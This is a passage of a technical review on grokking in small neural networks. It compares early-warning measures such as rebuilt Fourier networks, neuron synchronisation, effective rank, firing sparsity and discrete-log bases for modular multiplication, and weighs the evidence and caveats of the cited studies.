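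The paper then rebuilt each network from a few numbers per neuron: the strongest frequency in its input weights and the phases of the strongest waves in its three weight lists (for a, b and the output). It replaced the input weights with square waves and the output weights with a cosine, gave all the waves the same height and set the biases to zero. The rebuilt networks got 85.2% of the held-out pairs right. Applying the procedure to random weights gave about 1%, the rate expected by chance, so the procedure alone does not produce the accuracy.

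The paper demonstrates the square shape on finished networks. At memorisation, its evidence suggests that the frequencies and phases were already largely right, since rebuilding the network with cosines in both layers still gave 81.0% accuracy. The heights of the waves were less accurate. Keeping each neuron's learned heights and biases gave 37% to 63% accuracy across different shares of wrong training labels, compared with 67% to 86% when all the heights were equal.

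These results fit the account of He and colleagues, who divide grokking into a memorising stage, which produces the perturbed Fourier solution, and two generalising stages, in which weight decay prunes that solution's leftover frequencies. If they are right, phases should approach their final relationship early. A neuron's IPR should keep rising until weight decay finishes pruning, because it depends on how much energy the leftover frequencies hold. A researcher who tracked phases would therefore conclude that the mechanism formed much earlier than one who tracked sharpness would.

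The results may differ from those of the 2023 run partly because the tests differ. Rebuilding a network tests whether its weights contain the right frequencies and phases, while excluded loss tests whether its answers depend on the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues did not rebuild their network from its epoch-1,400 weights, so their measures cannot rule out that some of the structure was already present at that point.

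### Agreement between neurons as an early signal

Another possible early sign is that many neurons come to share one frequency, which Sivasankar calls synchronisation (*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, 2026). According to *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026), the first version of Sivasankar's paper reported that synchronisation preceded grokking on modular addition by about 1,700 steps on average. That version described synchronisation as a cause of grokking and as the earliest available predictor of the Fourier circuit.

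The current version withdraws both claims. The causal claim rested on an experiment that changed weight decay after the neurons had synchronised but never changed the synchronisation itself. The significance test was also faulty, because the shuffled data it used for comparison hardly varied. Sivasankar dropped the addition results from the new version, so the 1,700-step lead is not good evidence.

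The replacement experiments include 60 two-layer transformers that learned modular multiplication from 30% of the table, 20 for each of three moduli. For each first-layer neuron, Sivasankar averaged the activation over all input pairs with the same answer and found the strongest frequency in the averages, using a basis suited to multiplication. The measure of synchronisation is the share of neurons with the most common frequency, rescaled so that 0 is an even split and 1 is complete agreement. A network counts as synchronised when the measure reaches 0.5 and stays there for 500 steps.

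The table compares two steps for each network, the one at which it synchronised and the one at which its test accuracy reached 95%. The last two columns give the standard deviation across networks of the delay before that step.

| Modulus | Synchronised before generalising | Average lead (steps) | Spread of delay after memorisation | Spread of delay after synchronisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 19 of 20 | 1,960 | 613 | 1,356 |
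| 97 | 17 of 19 | 1,237 | 549 | 1,110 |
| 113 | 13 of 20 | 405 | 289 | 1,124 |

For moduli 59 and 97, synchronisation usually came during the plateau, after memorisation and before generalisation. However, a change before generalisation is weak evidence on its own that a measure has detected a mechanism, because any quantity that changes while a network fits its training data will change before grokking. Sivasankar trained 180 networks on nine tasks, and all 179 that generalised had memorised their training set first. On every task, memorisation preceded generalisation by a wider average margin than synchronisation did.

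The last two columns show how well each event would predict the generalising step if a researcher added the average delay to the step at which the event occurred. For modulus 113, the typical error would be about 289 steps when predicting from memorisation and 1,124 steps when predicting from synchronisation. All networks on a given task memorised at the same checkpoint, so the forecast from memorisation is just the average generalising time for that task. Across the nine tasks, the rank correlation between synchronisation time and generalising time was only 0.18.

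The 500-step requirement further reduces the advance warning. The rule appears to date synchronisation to the start of those 500 steps, but someone watching the run could confirm it only once all 500 had passed. For modulus 113, confirmation would come about 100 steps after the average network had generalised. Synchronisation in this layer may also be weak evidence about the main computation. In one addition network from the earlier work, removing the layer lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88 points.

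### Effective rank settles long after generalisation

Truong instead asked when a statistic stops changing. The statistic is effective rank, a smooth count of how many independent directions a weight matrix uses. Each direction i has a strength σ(i), called a singular value, and a share p(i) of the total energy:

p(i) = σ(i)² / Σ σ(j)²

effective rank = exp(−Σ p(i) log p(i))

Ten equally strong directions give an effective rank of 10. A Fourier embedding uses two directions for each frequency, so three equally strong frequencies would give 6.

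Truong trained fully connected networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, with six seeds for each setting. The settings differed in the total size of the weights, which Truong held at a fixed multiple of the size that ordinary training reaches at the transition. Truong defined generalisation as the step when median test accuracy reached 90%, and counted the embedding's rank as settled once it had completed 90% of the change from its value at that step to its final value.

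The rank settled a median of 17,000 steps after generalisation for multiplication and 18,000 for addition, about as long as the networks had taken to generalise. Tightening the tolerance for "settled" from 20% to 5% of the remaining drop raised the ratio of this delay to the generalisation time from 0.65 to 1.46. The more robust result is that the delay was at least 10,000 steps.

At the moment of generalisation, the rank was three to five times its final value. In the addition networks that generalised fastest, it fell from about 50 to about 7. A single reading could also hide differences between settings:

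| Weight size, relative to ordinary training | Rank when the network generalised | Final rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 46 | 42 |
| 1.05 | 48 | 12 |

The network with the smaller weights only partly generalised, with test accuracy levelling off near 99%, and its embedding never compressed. Stopping both runs at the transition would have missed this, because the two settings' solutions looked equally complex at that point.

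Fixing the weight size did not cause the overshoot, which also occurred with ordinary weight decay. In those runs, the median rank fell after generalisation from 37 to 18 for addition and from 35 to 18 for multiplication. In a one-layer transformer without normalisation, the rank at generalisation was about 1.3 times its final value for the embedding and about 1.5 times for the output matrix, and it took a median of about 27,000 more steps to settle. These networks trained unreliably, and only 16 of 21 runs with fixed weight size and 14 of 18 with ordinary weight decay reached 90% test accuracy.

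These results differ from those of a 2024 study by Yunis and colleagues, who reported that weights become low-rank at the same time as validation loss falls. Part of the difference may come from measuring different points on the curve, because most of a matrix's compression can happen at the transition, with the rest taking thousands more steps. Sharpness followed a similar pattern in the 2023 run. Test accuracy began to rise around epoch 10,000, but cleanup lasted until epoch 14,000, so a Gini coefficient measured when accuracy first rose would have been lower than the final one.

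Truong found that the amount of compression left at the transition depends on LayerNorm, which rescales each internal vector to a standard mean and spread. The comparison used ordinary weight decay and changed one part of the network at a time.

| Network | Share of the rank's fall complete at generalisation | Rank at generalisation, relative to final rank |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without LayerNorm | 0.87 | about 1.5 |
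| Fully connected network | 0.66 | about 1.5 |
| Transformer with LayerNorm | 0.25 | about 3.2 |

Adding LayerNorm therefore moved most of the compression from before generalisation to after it. This may be because LayerNorm makes a network insensitive to the scale of its inputs, so it can answer correctly before the embedding has compressed. Truong tested this explanation against a criterion set in advance by normalising only the size of the embedding's output. With that change, 0.90 of the compression was complete at generalisation, so insensitivity to scale does not explain the effect. These comparisons used few seeds and stopped at 60,000 steps, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

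Studies that use different normalisation can easily report different timings. Nanda and colleagues used no LayerNorm, while Sivasankar's transformers had it in every layer, which could explain some of the difference between their timings.

The last measured value can also be temporary. In some fully connected networks with weak weight decay, the rank was about 22 at generalisation, plateaued, and then fell to about 4 as the total size of the weights roughly doubled. Truong therefore checks that the final value has levelled off before using it as a reference.

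### A plateau with almost no early signs

In modular addition, restricted loss starts to fall thousands of epochs before test loss. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tests whether restricted loss gives a similar early warning in parity matching, where the network receives two numbers from 0 to 47 and must say whether their parities match. The correct answers form a checkerboard on the 48 × 48 grid of inputs, so a researcher knows in advance which component of the output to keep when computing restricted loss.

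In the four runs that Lin and Wang examined, restricted loss stayed near chance through almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. Excluded loss rose only around the time of generalisation, as did the checkerboard's share of the energy in the last hidden layer. The distance of the weights from their starting values levelled off early in training. A measure that changes long before test accuracy on one task can therefore change only slightly before it on another, even when the researcher knows the right component.

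Lin and Wang found an earlier change by intervening on training. They restarted a network from a saved point on the plateau, raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, returned it to its original value, and recorded when the network generalised. In their main example, the network had memorised by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at epoch 9,625. Before about epoch 5,000, the size and direction of the change in weight decay had no consistent effect. After about epoch 5,000 to 5,500, larger increases made the network generalise sooner and larger decreases made it generalise later.

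This pattern appeared about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, while accuracy was still at chance. Lin and Wang found similar patterns in 30 networks trained on parity matching, 24 on sparse parity and 16 on modular addition. They interpret the pattern's appearance as the point when weight decay begins to determine how quickly the network progresses towards generalisation. The total size of the weights did not show a similar change in parity matching, where it stayed within about 4% of its value at memorisation for most of the plateau.

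In practice, however, the test does not give early warning, because Lin and Wang had to train every altered copy until it generalised before they could tell whether the delays were ordered. Their example required 3,310 copies of one network.

### Explaining a transition and forecasting it

Nanda and colleagues can explain a transition in hindsight with their measures, but they say they lack a general theory that would predict when one will happen. To forecast a transition, a researcher must calculate the measure from the network's current state and set the alarm threshold in advance. The researcher must also test the alarm on networks that never generalise, to count false alarms.

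The rebuilt networks in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* show why that last requirement matters. Rebuilding needs only the current weights and a guess about the type of algorithm, so a researcher could do it during training. The paper also includes networks trained with some wrong labels, which allow a check for false alarms.

| Share of wrong training labels | Rebuilt network's accuracy at memorisation | Original network's accuracy at the end of training |
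|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.2% | 99.98% |
| 5% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 84.0% | 55.2% |
| 20% | 78.0% | 5.2% |
| 30% | 67.6% | 0.4% |

A network with a rebuilt accuracy of 84% at memorisation could go on to generalise almost perfectly or get only about half the test pairs right. Networks trained with 20% wrong labels would also pass a 75% threshold on average, though they almost completely fail to generalise. The rebuilt accuracy shows that useful frequencies and phases are present, but not whether training will remove the weights that interfere with them.

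The other studies provide little evidence about false alarms because almost all the networks they analysed generalised. In Sivasankar's study, all but one of 180 networks generalised. Lin and Wang trained 1,000 networks on parity matching, of which 177 reached 95% test accuracy by the end. They kept only the 105 with a long plateau and a fairly sharp rise, and analysed the first 30. This selection suits studying what happens before a clean transition, but it excludes the networks on which an alarm would be most likely to fail.

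Using more settings can also change a result about timing. Truong first tested whether the size of the weights determined when the rank settled. The rank correlation was 0.95 with five settings for addition but only 0.29 with nine settings, and Truong withdrew the idea that one clock governed both generalisation and compression.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes spectral entropy as a predictive measure. It is closely related to effective rank, which is the exponential of this kind of entropy. The paper pairs it with Fourier alignment, calculated from the ten strongest directions in the network's representation. Using a different number of directions changes the values but not the three-phase pattern. Researchers can use spectral entropy without knowing the task's basis, but Truong's results suggest caution at the transition, when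 such a measure may still be far from its final value.

Truong also describes detectors designed for forecasting. One uses patterns in the training trajectory to separate runs that will grok from runs that won't, and its choice of threshold trades false alarms against lead time. Another compares distances within and between answer classes on held-out examples. Sivasankar suggests that a good predictor would need to track both the decay of the memorising solution and the growth of the general one, and that researchers should judge it by its error on runs they did not use to design it.

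The table gives some timing results in epochs and others in steps, which are not interchangeable. In Sivasankar's experiments with modulus 113, each step used 512 of roughly 3,800 training pairs, so the average lead of 405 steps was only about 55 epochs.

| Measure | Timing relative to generalisation | Set-up | Runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss | Starts to rise about 8,000 epochs before test loss drops | One-layer transformer, addition modulo 113 | 1 | Nanda and colleagues |
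| Restricted loss | Starts to fall during circuit formation, before test loss drops | Same | 5 | Nanda and colleagues |
| Gini coefficient of the weight spectra | Rises sharply as test loss drops | Same | 5 | Nanda and colleagues |
| Accuracy of a rebuilt network | 85.2% at memorisation, when the original network scores 0% | Fully connected ReLU network, addition modulo 97 | 15 | *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* |
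| Synchronisation of neurons | 405 to 1,960 steps before, on average | Two-layer transformer with LayerNorm, multiplication with three moduli | 60 | Sivasankar |
| Effective rank of the embedding | Settles 17,000 to 18,000 steps after | Fully connected network, addition and multiplication modulo 59 | 6 for each of 16 settings | Truong |
| Effective rank of the embedding | Settles about 27,000 steps after | One-layer transformer without normalisation, addition modulo 59 | 21, of which 16 generalised | Truong |
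| Restricted loss | Falls about 50 epochs before test loss | Fully connected network, parity matching | 4 | Lin and Wang |
| Response to brief changes in weight decay | Becomes ordered about 4,000 epochs before 90% test accuracy | Same | 30, selected from 1,000 | Lin and Wang |

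## Firing sparsity: how many neurons are active

Most of the measures discussed so far depend on a guess about the task, such as the Fourier basis for addition, but firing sparsity does not. A researcher runs inputs through the network and counts the silent neurons, which is as easy for a network that classifies images as for one that does modular addition. The count is hard to interpret, however, because it also responds to training settings that have little to do with generalisation.

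### What the statistic counts

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, gives the usual formula. For D inputs and a layer of n neurons,

S = (1/D) × Σ over inputs i of (1/n) × Σ over neurons j of [a(i, j) < τ],

where a(i, j) is the activation of neuron j on input i, τ is a threshold, and the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. A higher S means fewer active neurons. For ReLU neurons the threshold has to be above zero, or nothing would fall below it.

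The average does not show which neurons are silent. Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, call a neuron inactive if it outputs zero on the whole training set, and dead if it becomes inactive during training and stays that way. A dead ReLU neuron receives no gradient from the loss, so training seldom revives it. A rarely active neuron still fires on a few inputs and can matter a great deal for those. The term "sparse subnetwork" refers instead to a small group of neurons that reproduces the network's answers by itself, however often the remaining neurons fire.

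A layer of 100 neurons has a firing sparsity of 50% if every neuron fires on half of the inputs, but also if 50 neurons are dead and the other 50 fire on every input. In either case, ten neurons with large output weights might determine every answer.

### A perfectly tuned neuron fires half the time

In modular addition we can work out how often a sharply tuned neuron fires. Take a ReLU neuron with no bias (no added constant) that receives

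cos(wa + f) + cos(wb + f) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + f).

Shifting both inputs by half a cycle reverses the sign of both cosines on the left. Each input pair that switches the neuron on therefore has a partner that switches it off, so the neuron fires on half of all pairs.

With an odd modulus, no whole number is exactly half a cycle, so the share of pairs with positive input is only approximately half. For modulus 113 and phase f = 0, let x and y be ka and kb reduced to the range −56 to 56. The input is positive exactly when |x| + |y| is at most 56, which holds for 2 × 56 × 57 + 1 = 6,385 of the 12,769 pairs, or 50.0%. The frequency k does not affect the count.

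An untrained neuron with random weights and no bias also fires on about half of the pairs on average, since its input is as likely to be negative as positive. Training could therefore turn random neurons into perfect single-frequency neurons while firing sparsity stays at about 50%.

A bias changes this share. A neuron that receives cos(wa) + cos(wb) − 1 fires on about 18% of pairs, and with + 1 instead it fires on about 82%. A ReLU version of the lookup-table network of Morwani and colleagues, with positive single-spike weights, would be much sparser. Each neuron would fire only when a or b matches its spike, on 225 pairs.

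| ReLU neuron, modulus 113 | Spectrum of its input weights | Share of pairs on which it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no bias | Spread out | About 50% on average |
| One wave, no bias | Single frequency | 50% |
| One wave, bias of −1 | Single frequency | About 18% |
| One wave, bias of +1 | Single frequency | About 82% |
| One spike for each input | Flat | 1.8% |

A network of neurons like those in the last row would have a firing sparsity of 98%, even though it only stores answers. On this task, then, firing sparsity doesn't indicate whether a network uses the Fourier algorithm.

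### A sparse subnetwork takes over

The best evidence that grokking involves some kind of sparsity comes from sparse parity, the task of finding which few bits in a string determine its label. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) used strings of 40 bits, each +1 or −1, and labeled each string with the product of three hidden bits. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 examples with weight decay, using five random seeds.

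At each stage of training, they ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and removed those with the smallest weights, keeping the fewest neurons that still gave the same prediction as the full network on every input. They call the number of remaining neurons the network's effective sparsity, though a lower number means a sparser network. Effective sparsity fell by orders of magnitude just as test loss dropped. The final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

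Those sizes suggest how the networks solved the task. A network can compute the parity of three bits with eight neurons, one for each possible combination of the bits. Merrill and colleagues also found a construction with six neurons. A four-neuron solution exists too, but none of the five runs found it, so training did not arrive at the smallest network.

Merrill and colleagues then followed the neurons of the final subnetwork back through training and compared them with all the other neurons and with a random group of the same size. The average weight size of the three groups was similar until slightly before the transition, when the weights of the future subnetwork began to grow rapidly. From the transition onwards, these few neurons alone matched the full network's test predictions, while the agreement of the remaining neurons declined. They think the growth probably caused the subnetwork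 to take over, but they observed the growth without manipulating it, so the evidence is mainly the timing. They found consistent results with smaller weight decay and with a parity of four bits.

In at least some tasks, the dense network that dominates before the transition does more than memorise. When Merrill and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on modular addition, test accuracy before grokking was above chance. It matched the share of test pairs that a network could answer by swapping a and b and looking up the swapped pair in the training set. On division, where swapping changes the answer, accuracy before grokking was close to zero.

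None of these measurements shows how often the neurons fire. In the eight-neuron construction, each neuron fires on one input in eight. Suppose the weights of the other 992 neurons have shrunk to tiny values, but these neurons still give a small positive output on half of the inputs. Counting exact zeros gives a firing sparsity of 50.3%, and raising the threshold above those tiny outputs gives 99.9%, so a researcher could report either number for the same network.

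### Inactive neurons on images and in arithmetic

Golechha tested firing sparsity outside algorithmic tasks, on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. The network had three layers, with 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, and trained on only 1,000 images. To delay generalization, Golechha multiplied the initial weights by 8, following earlier work. Firing sparsity levelled off just before test accuracy rose.

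It did so again in a second run, in which Golechha changed the loss to reward large weights slightly, and the network grokked while its total weight size grew. This is useful evidence that grokking does not require shrinking weights. The plateau is less convincing as a warning sign, because someone watching the run would have to tell a lasting plateau from a pause, and Golechha doesn't give a rule for doing so or a value for τ. The results on a second task, classifying film reviews with a recurrent network, are limited.

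The evidence from modular addition is mixed. *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, by Ahmed Salah and David Yevick, studied a network with a hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons, trained on half of the addition table modulo 53. The percentage of inactive neurons fell quickly during memorisation and then rose. With stronger weight decay, both the minimum and generalisation came sooner. Salah and Yevick conclude that the curve could help to predict grokking, but weight decay may simply hasten both events.

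In their abstract and conclusion, however, they describe the percentage of inactive neurons as decreasing during generalisation. The two descriptions are compatible only if this percentage reaches its minimum partway through the rise in test accuracy. In that case, the later increase in inactive neurons could not serve as an early warning.

### The Ising experiment

In *Grokking in the Ising Model*, Hutchison and Yevick (2025) trained a network with four hidden layers of 48 ReLU neurons to sort 8 × 8 grids of spins into four energy ranges. The grids come from the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism in which each spin points up or down. They multiplied the initial weights by 7 and used weight decay. The network overfitted for a long time, then reached a test accuracy of about 83%.

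Between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, while the network grokked, many neurons became inactive and many weights approached zero. The plotted statistic, the share of weights smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, measures weight sparsity. It rose during grokking, most strongly in the deepest layers, and changed little afterwards. Hutchison and Yevick obtained similar results with tanh neurons, which seldom become inactive as ReLU neurons do because tanh has no flat region at zero.

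In their control, the share of small weights stayed constant and no grokking occurred. This doesn't clearly show that sparsification and grokking go together, because the control used both PyTorch's default initial weights and zero weight decay, and the main experiment used neither. In their other runs, a network with zero weight decay and large initial weights never generalised, and its test accuracy stayed at about 55%. The default initial weights suppressed grokking even with weight decay. "No grokking" can therefore mean that a network never generalises or that it generalises without a delay, and a constant share of small weights doesn't distinguish the two.

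### Generalising without becoming sparse

Dropout provides a more direct test of whether networks need to become sparse to generalise. Hutchison and Yevick added it to a wider version of their Ising network, with 144 neurons per layer. A dropout rate of 4% was enough to speed up generalisation. At rates above about 5%, training and test accuracy rose at roughly the same time, and the number of significant neurons stayed roughly constant. In this network, at least, generalisation did not depend on a shrinking set of neurons. Golechha also found that 30% dropout removed the delay in generalisation on MNIST.

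Imposing sparsity can also speed up generalization. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) compares ordinary small transformers with mixture-of-experts versions, in which a router sends each input to only some of several groups of neurons, called experts. On modular addition, the routed networks reached 99% test accuracy after about 8,700 epochs, versus about 24,000 for the ordinary ones. All 20 routed networks grokked within 40,000 epochs, compared with 12 of the 20 ordinary ones. A control with a single expert, which kept the extra loss term used in routing but had no experts to choose between, gave no speed-up.

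Dropout of 30% produced an even larger speed-up than routing, so the paper treats the speed-up as a side effect of sparse training on optimisation. Dropout silences neurons only during training, so its success suggests that interrupting neurons matters more than ending up with a permanently sparse network. The type of sparsity also matters, since the penalty on absolute weights described earlier prevented grokking.

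### Sparsity kept rising while accuracy collapsed

The strongest evidence against firing sparsity as a sign of generalisation comes from training a network long after it has grokked. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Hari Prakash and Charles Martin repeated the MNIST experiment with the same kind of network, 1,000 training images and initial weights multiplied by 8, but removed weight decay and trained for 10 million steps, 100 times as long as Golechha had.

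Training accuracy was essentially perfect from about 100,000 steps. Test accuracy began to climb at about the same point, peaked at around 1 million steps, and then fell to about 50% while training accuracy stayed perfect. The paper calls this last phase anti-grokking. Its abstract describes the phase as a return to chance, which overstates the drop, because guessing among ten digits would give 10%.

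Firing sparsity generally rose throughout. It had a small dip or bend near peak test accuracy, then increased slightly through the collapse. Its value late in the collapse was similar to its value at peak accuracy, although the network had lost much of its ability to classify new images.

The dip in firing sparsity also fails to distinguish a network that is about to collapse from one that will remain stable. A control with a weight decay of 0.01 showed a similar dip, but its test accuracy fell only slightly and then stayed near its peak for a long time. The dip may still mark some change in the network around its best performance.

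Golechha's two other measures did no better. Absolute weight entropy, which falls as weights become concentrated in fewer entries, dropped sharply during the collapse, even though Golechha had linked a sharp drop to generalisation. The other measure, how much the outputs change when a tenth of the weights are set to zero, stayed low.

Prakash and Martin compare these measures with a diagnostic of their own. Martin develops WeightWatcher, the software that computes it, so they have an interest in the outcome. WeightWatcher shuffles the entries of a weight matrix and compares the resulting eigenvalues with the range expected from random numbers. Any eigenvalue far outside that range counts as a "Correlation Trap". Shuffling removes any pattern in how the weights are arranged but keeps their values, so a few weights of extremely large magnitude can cause a trap. During the collapse, the first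 layer contained a weight of about −14.8.

| Average number of traps | Before generalising | At peak test accuracy | After 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| No weight decay, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight decay, first layer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight decay, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rise in the first layer is clear, but traps also appeared with weight decay, when accuracy barely fell. The zeros at the peak are less certain, because *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (Prakash and Martin, 2025), an earlier account of the experiment, lists one trap in each layer at that point in the run without weight decay.

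Prakash and Martin's follow-up paper, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), also makes trap counts look less decisive as a diagnostic. They found the same collapse in a GPT-2-style language model trained on artificial facts, again with a rise in traps. But when they replaced individual traps with random vectors, test accuracy usually fell further or barely changed. They now separate harmful traps from benign ones and warn against using trap counts as universal scores of quality or safety. The failure of firing sparsity is visible in its own curve, so it doesn't depend on how reliable trap counts are.

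Prakash and Martin compared firing sparsity with accuracy only in the MNIST network. They also trained a transformer on addition modulo 113, using the same layer sizes as Nanda and colleagues, and its accuracy collapsed too. They did not report this transformer's firing sparsity, but they measured the spectrum of its embedding. The table gives the total share of energy at the three strongest frequencies, 6, 16 and 49.

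| Stage | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Embedding energy at three frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generalising | 100% | 13% | 28% |
| Peak | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| After the collapse | 100% | 60% | 12% |

If the energy were spread evenly, about 5% of it would be at these frequencies. In this network, spectral concentration rose with test accuracy and fell when accuracy collapsed. Firing sparsity did not track accuracy this way on MNIST, but a direct comparison would require measuring both statistics in the same network.

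### Threshold, weight decay and initial scale

Neither Golechha nor Prakash and Martin list a value for τ among their settings, but the choice of τ can decide the result. Multiplying the input of the tuned neuron without bias by a factor A doesn't change the wave the neuron follows, but it can change the share of activations below the threshold. That share is about 50% if A is much larger than τ, about 82% if A equals τ, and 100% if A is half of τ or less.

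Weight decay shrinks A, so it can raise firing sparsity without silencing any neuron. It can also push weights below the threshold used in the Ising experiment. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, all networks of width 512 had a typical weight size of about 0.022 when they grokked, whatever their architecture or activation function. If weights of that size followed a normal distribution, 35% of them would be smaller than 0.01 in absolute value through shrinkage alone.

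Weight decay can also kill neurons. When Dufort-Labbé and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network, stronger penalties on the weights left more dead neurons, and so did higher learning rates and smaller batches. The number of dead neurons rose suddenly early in training, and few recovered. These settings also affect how fast a network learns, so a study that varies one of them can find a correlation between sparsity and generalisation even if neither influences the other.

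The initial weight scale similarly affects measured sparsity. Multiplying all weights by 8 makes the activations of the first hidden layer 8 times as large and those of the second up to 64 times as large, so activations exceed a fixed τ much more easily in the second layer than in the first. The scale also controls the delay before grokking. Besides the modular addition result described earlier, Manning-Coe and colleagues found that networks on an Ising task began to grok when the initial weights were multiplied by about 3. Golechha, Prakash and Martin, and Hutchison and Yevick all used factors of 7 or 8, so their sparsity curves start from larger weights than ordinary training would use.

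Setting τ as a fraction of each layer's average activation would remove most of the dependence on scale, and counting exact zeros separately would identify silent neurons. In the MNIST run without weight decay, the total weight size kept growing, which would tend to lift activations above a fixed threshold, so the rise in sparsity probably reflects neurons that had fallen silent. Neuron death could explain why the rise continued as generalisation collapsed, because a ReLU neuron can die at any stage of training and rarely recovers. Counting dead neurons at each checkpoint would test this.

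## Choosing the basis: multiplication, other groups and basis-free measures

Unlike firing sparsity, a neuron's spectrum depends on the choice of basis. In the wrong basis, even a perfectly tuned neuron can look like noise, and multiplication modulo a prime is an exact example.

### Turning multiplication into addition

Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through every number from 1 to 6:

3⁰ = 1, 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4, 3⁵ = 5.

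Modulo 7, 3⁶ = 1, and the powers of 3 then repeat. Mathematicians call 3 a generator, and the exponent that produces a number is that number's discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers means adding their logarithms. For 2 × 6, the logarithms are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and 3⁵ = 5 is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The logarithms wrap around at 6 rather than 7. For 6 × 4, they add up to 7, which wraps to 1, and 3¹ = 3 is the remainder when 24 is divided by 7.

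Every prime has a generator, so multiplying the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113 is the same as adding their discrete logarithms modulo 112. A network can therefore multiply with the rotation algorithm if its embedding represents each input a with waves in the logarithm of a instead of waves in a. Zero has no logarithm and needs separate treatment.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* found such waves in a transformer trained on multiplication without zero, with the same size and training settings as that of Nanda and colleagues. In the logarithm basis, the transformer had four key frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56), and 496 of its 512 neurons had more than 85% of their energy at one frequency. No neuron passed that threshold in the ordinary basis. On average, a neuron's strongest frequency held 92.5% of its energy in the logarithm basis and 5.4% in the ordinary basis.

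Networks trained with ten prime moduli from 59 to 113 had four to seven key frequencies each. With modulus 113, about 80% of random seeds produced the same mechanism. Changing the generator does not affect these results, because it multiplies every logarithm by a constant, which only reorders the frequencies.

### Why the ordinary spectrum is flat

The ordinary basis hides the structure because a sine and cosine of the same frequency in the logarithm have equal combined power at every non-zero ordinary frequency. The ordinary wave of frequency k has the same value at a as the wave of frequency 1 has at ka, so measuring frequency k in a list gives the same result as moving each entry from a to ka and measuring frequency 1. This move adds log k to every logarithm, which shifts a wave in the logarithm sideways. The shift turns the sine and cosine into mixtures of the same two waves and leaves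 their total power unchanged, so the pair has the same power at frequency k as at frequency 1.

The table shows this for modulus 7 and the slowest wave in the logarithm, with the entry for 0 set to zero. Power is the squared magnitude of the Fourier sum.

| Ordinary frequency | Power in cos(2π log(a)/6) | Power in sin(2π log(a)/6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 5.95 | 7 |
| 2 | 2.57 | 4.43 | 7 |
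| 3 | 6.89 | 0.11 | 7 |

The total always equals the modulus, a property of Gauss sums. An embedding that holds both waves therefore has a flat ordinary spectrum, with a Gini coefficient of 0.

A single wave spreads its energy less evenly across ordinary frequencies, but none of them can hold more than 4/(P − 1) of it. For modulus 113 that is 3.6%, less than half of the roughly 8% that the strongest frequency holds in an average untrained neuron. In the ordinary basis, a perfectly tuned multiplication neuron therefore looks less sharp than an average untrained one. So a flat spectrum is evidence against periodic structure only if the researcher has reason to think the basis fits the task.

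### Different operations in the ordinary basis

Two years before that analysis, Furuta and colleagues studied many operations in the ordinary basis. They trained one-layer transformers modulo 97, usually on 30% of the table, and found that addition used a few frequencies while multiplication used all of them, with larger cosine parts than sine parts. Fourier Frequency Density, the fraction of frequencies that are strong, stayed at 1 for multiplication throughout training, the same value as for random weights. To detect the cosine bias, they used the Fourier Coefficient Ratio, which divides the smaller of the cosine and sine parts by the larger at each frequency, then averages over frequencies. It is 1 if the two parts are equally large at every frequency, and 0 if each frequency has only one of them.

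Discrete logarithms probably explain the bias. The logarithm of −1 is half a cycle, so a wave with an even frequency in the logarithm has the same value at a and −a and contains only ordinary cosines. A wave with an odd frequency changes sign between a and −a and contains only sines. A network that used only even frequencies would give every answer c the same score as −c, so it needs at least one odd frequency. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, the odd frequency was 47. A network that relied mostly on even frequencies would therefore show a cosine bias. Zero may also contribute, because Furuta and colleagues kept it in the data, and a large embedding entry at 0 adds equal cosines at every frequency and no sines.

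The ratio gives every frequency equal weight, so in an addition network it mostly reflects the dozens of background frequencies rather than the few that matter. Random weights in an embedding with 128 rows would score about 0.93, which helps explain why the ratio stayed high for addition.

| Operation | Spectrum of the embedding | Which measure falls with grokking |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | A few frequencies | Fourier Frequency Density |
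| a − b | A few frequencies | Fourier Frequency Density |
| a × b | All frequencies, larger cosines | Fourier Coefficient Ratio |
| a² + b² | Larger cosines, as in multiplication | Mainly Fourier Coefficient Ratio |
| (a + b)² | A few frequencies | Both |
| a² + ab + b² | No sparse pattern | Fourier Frequency Density does not change |

For a² + b², the neuron-logit map was sparse, as in addition, but the embedding resembled that of multiplication. This makes sense because the network has to square two numbers and then add them. The cosine bias also makes sense, because a and −a have the same square. For sums of odd powers, where a and −a give different results, the Fourier Coefficient Ratio fell less and Fourier Frequency Density fell more.

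In the last row, networks trained on 30% of the table for a² + ab + b² reached only 34% test accuracy, and networks needed 80% of the table to generalise. The networks trained on 30% had not learned the rule, so a missing pattern in them does not suggest that the researcher chose the wrong basis.

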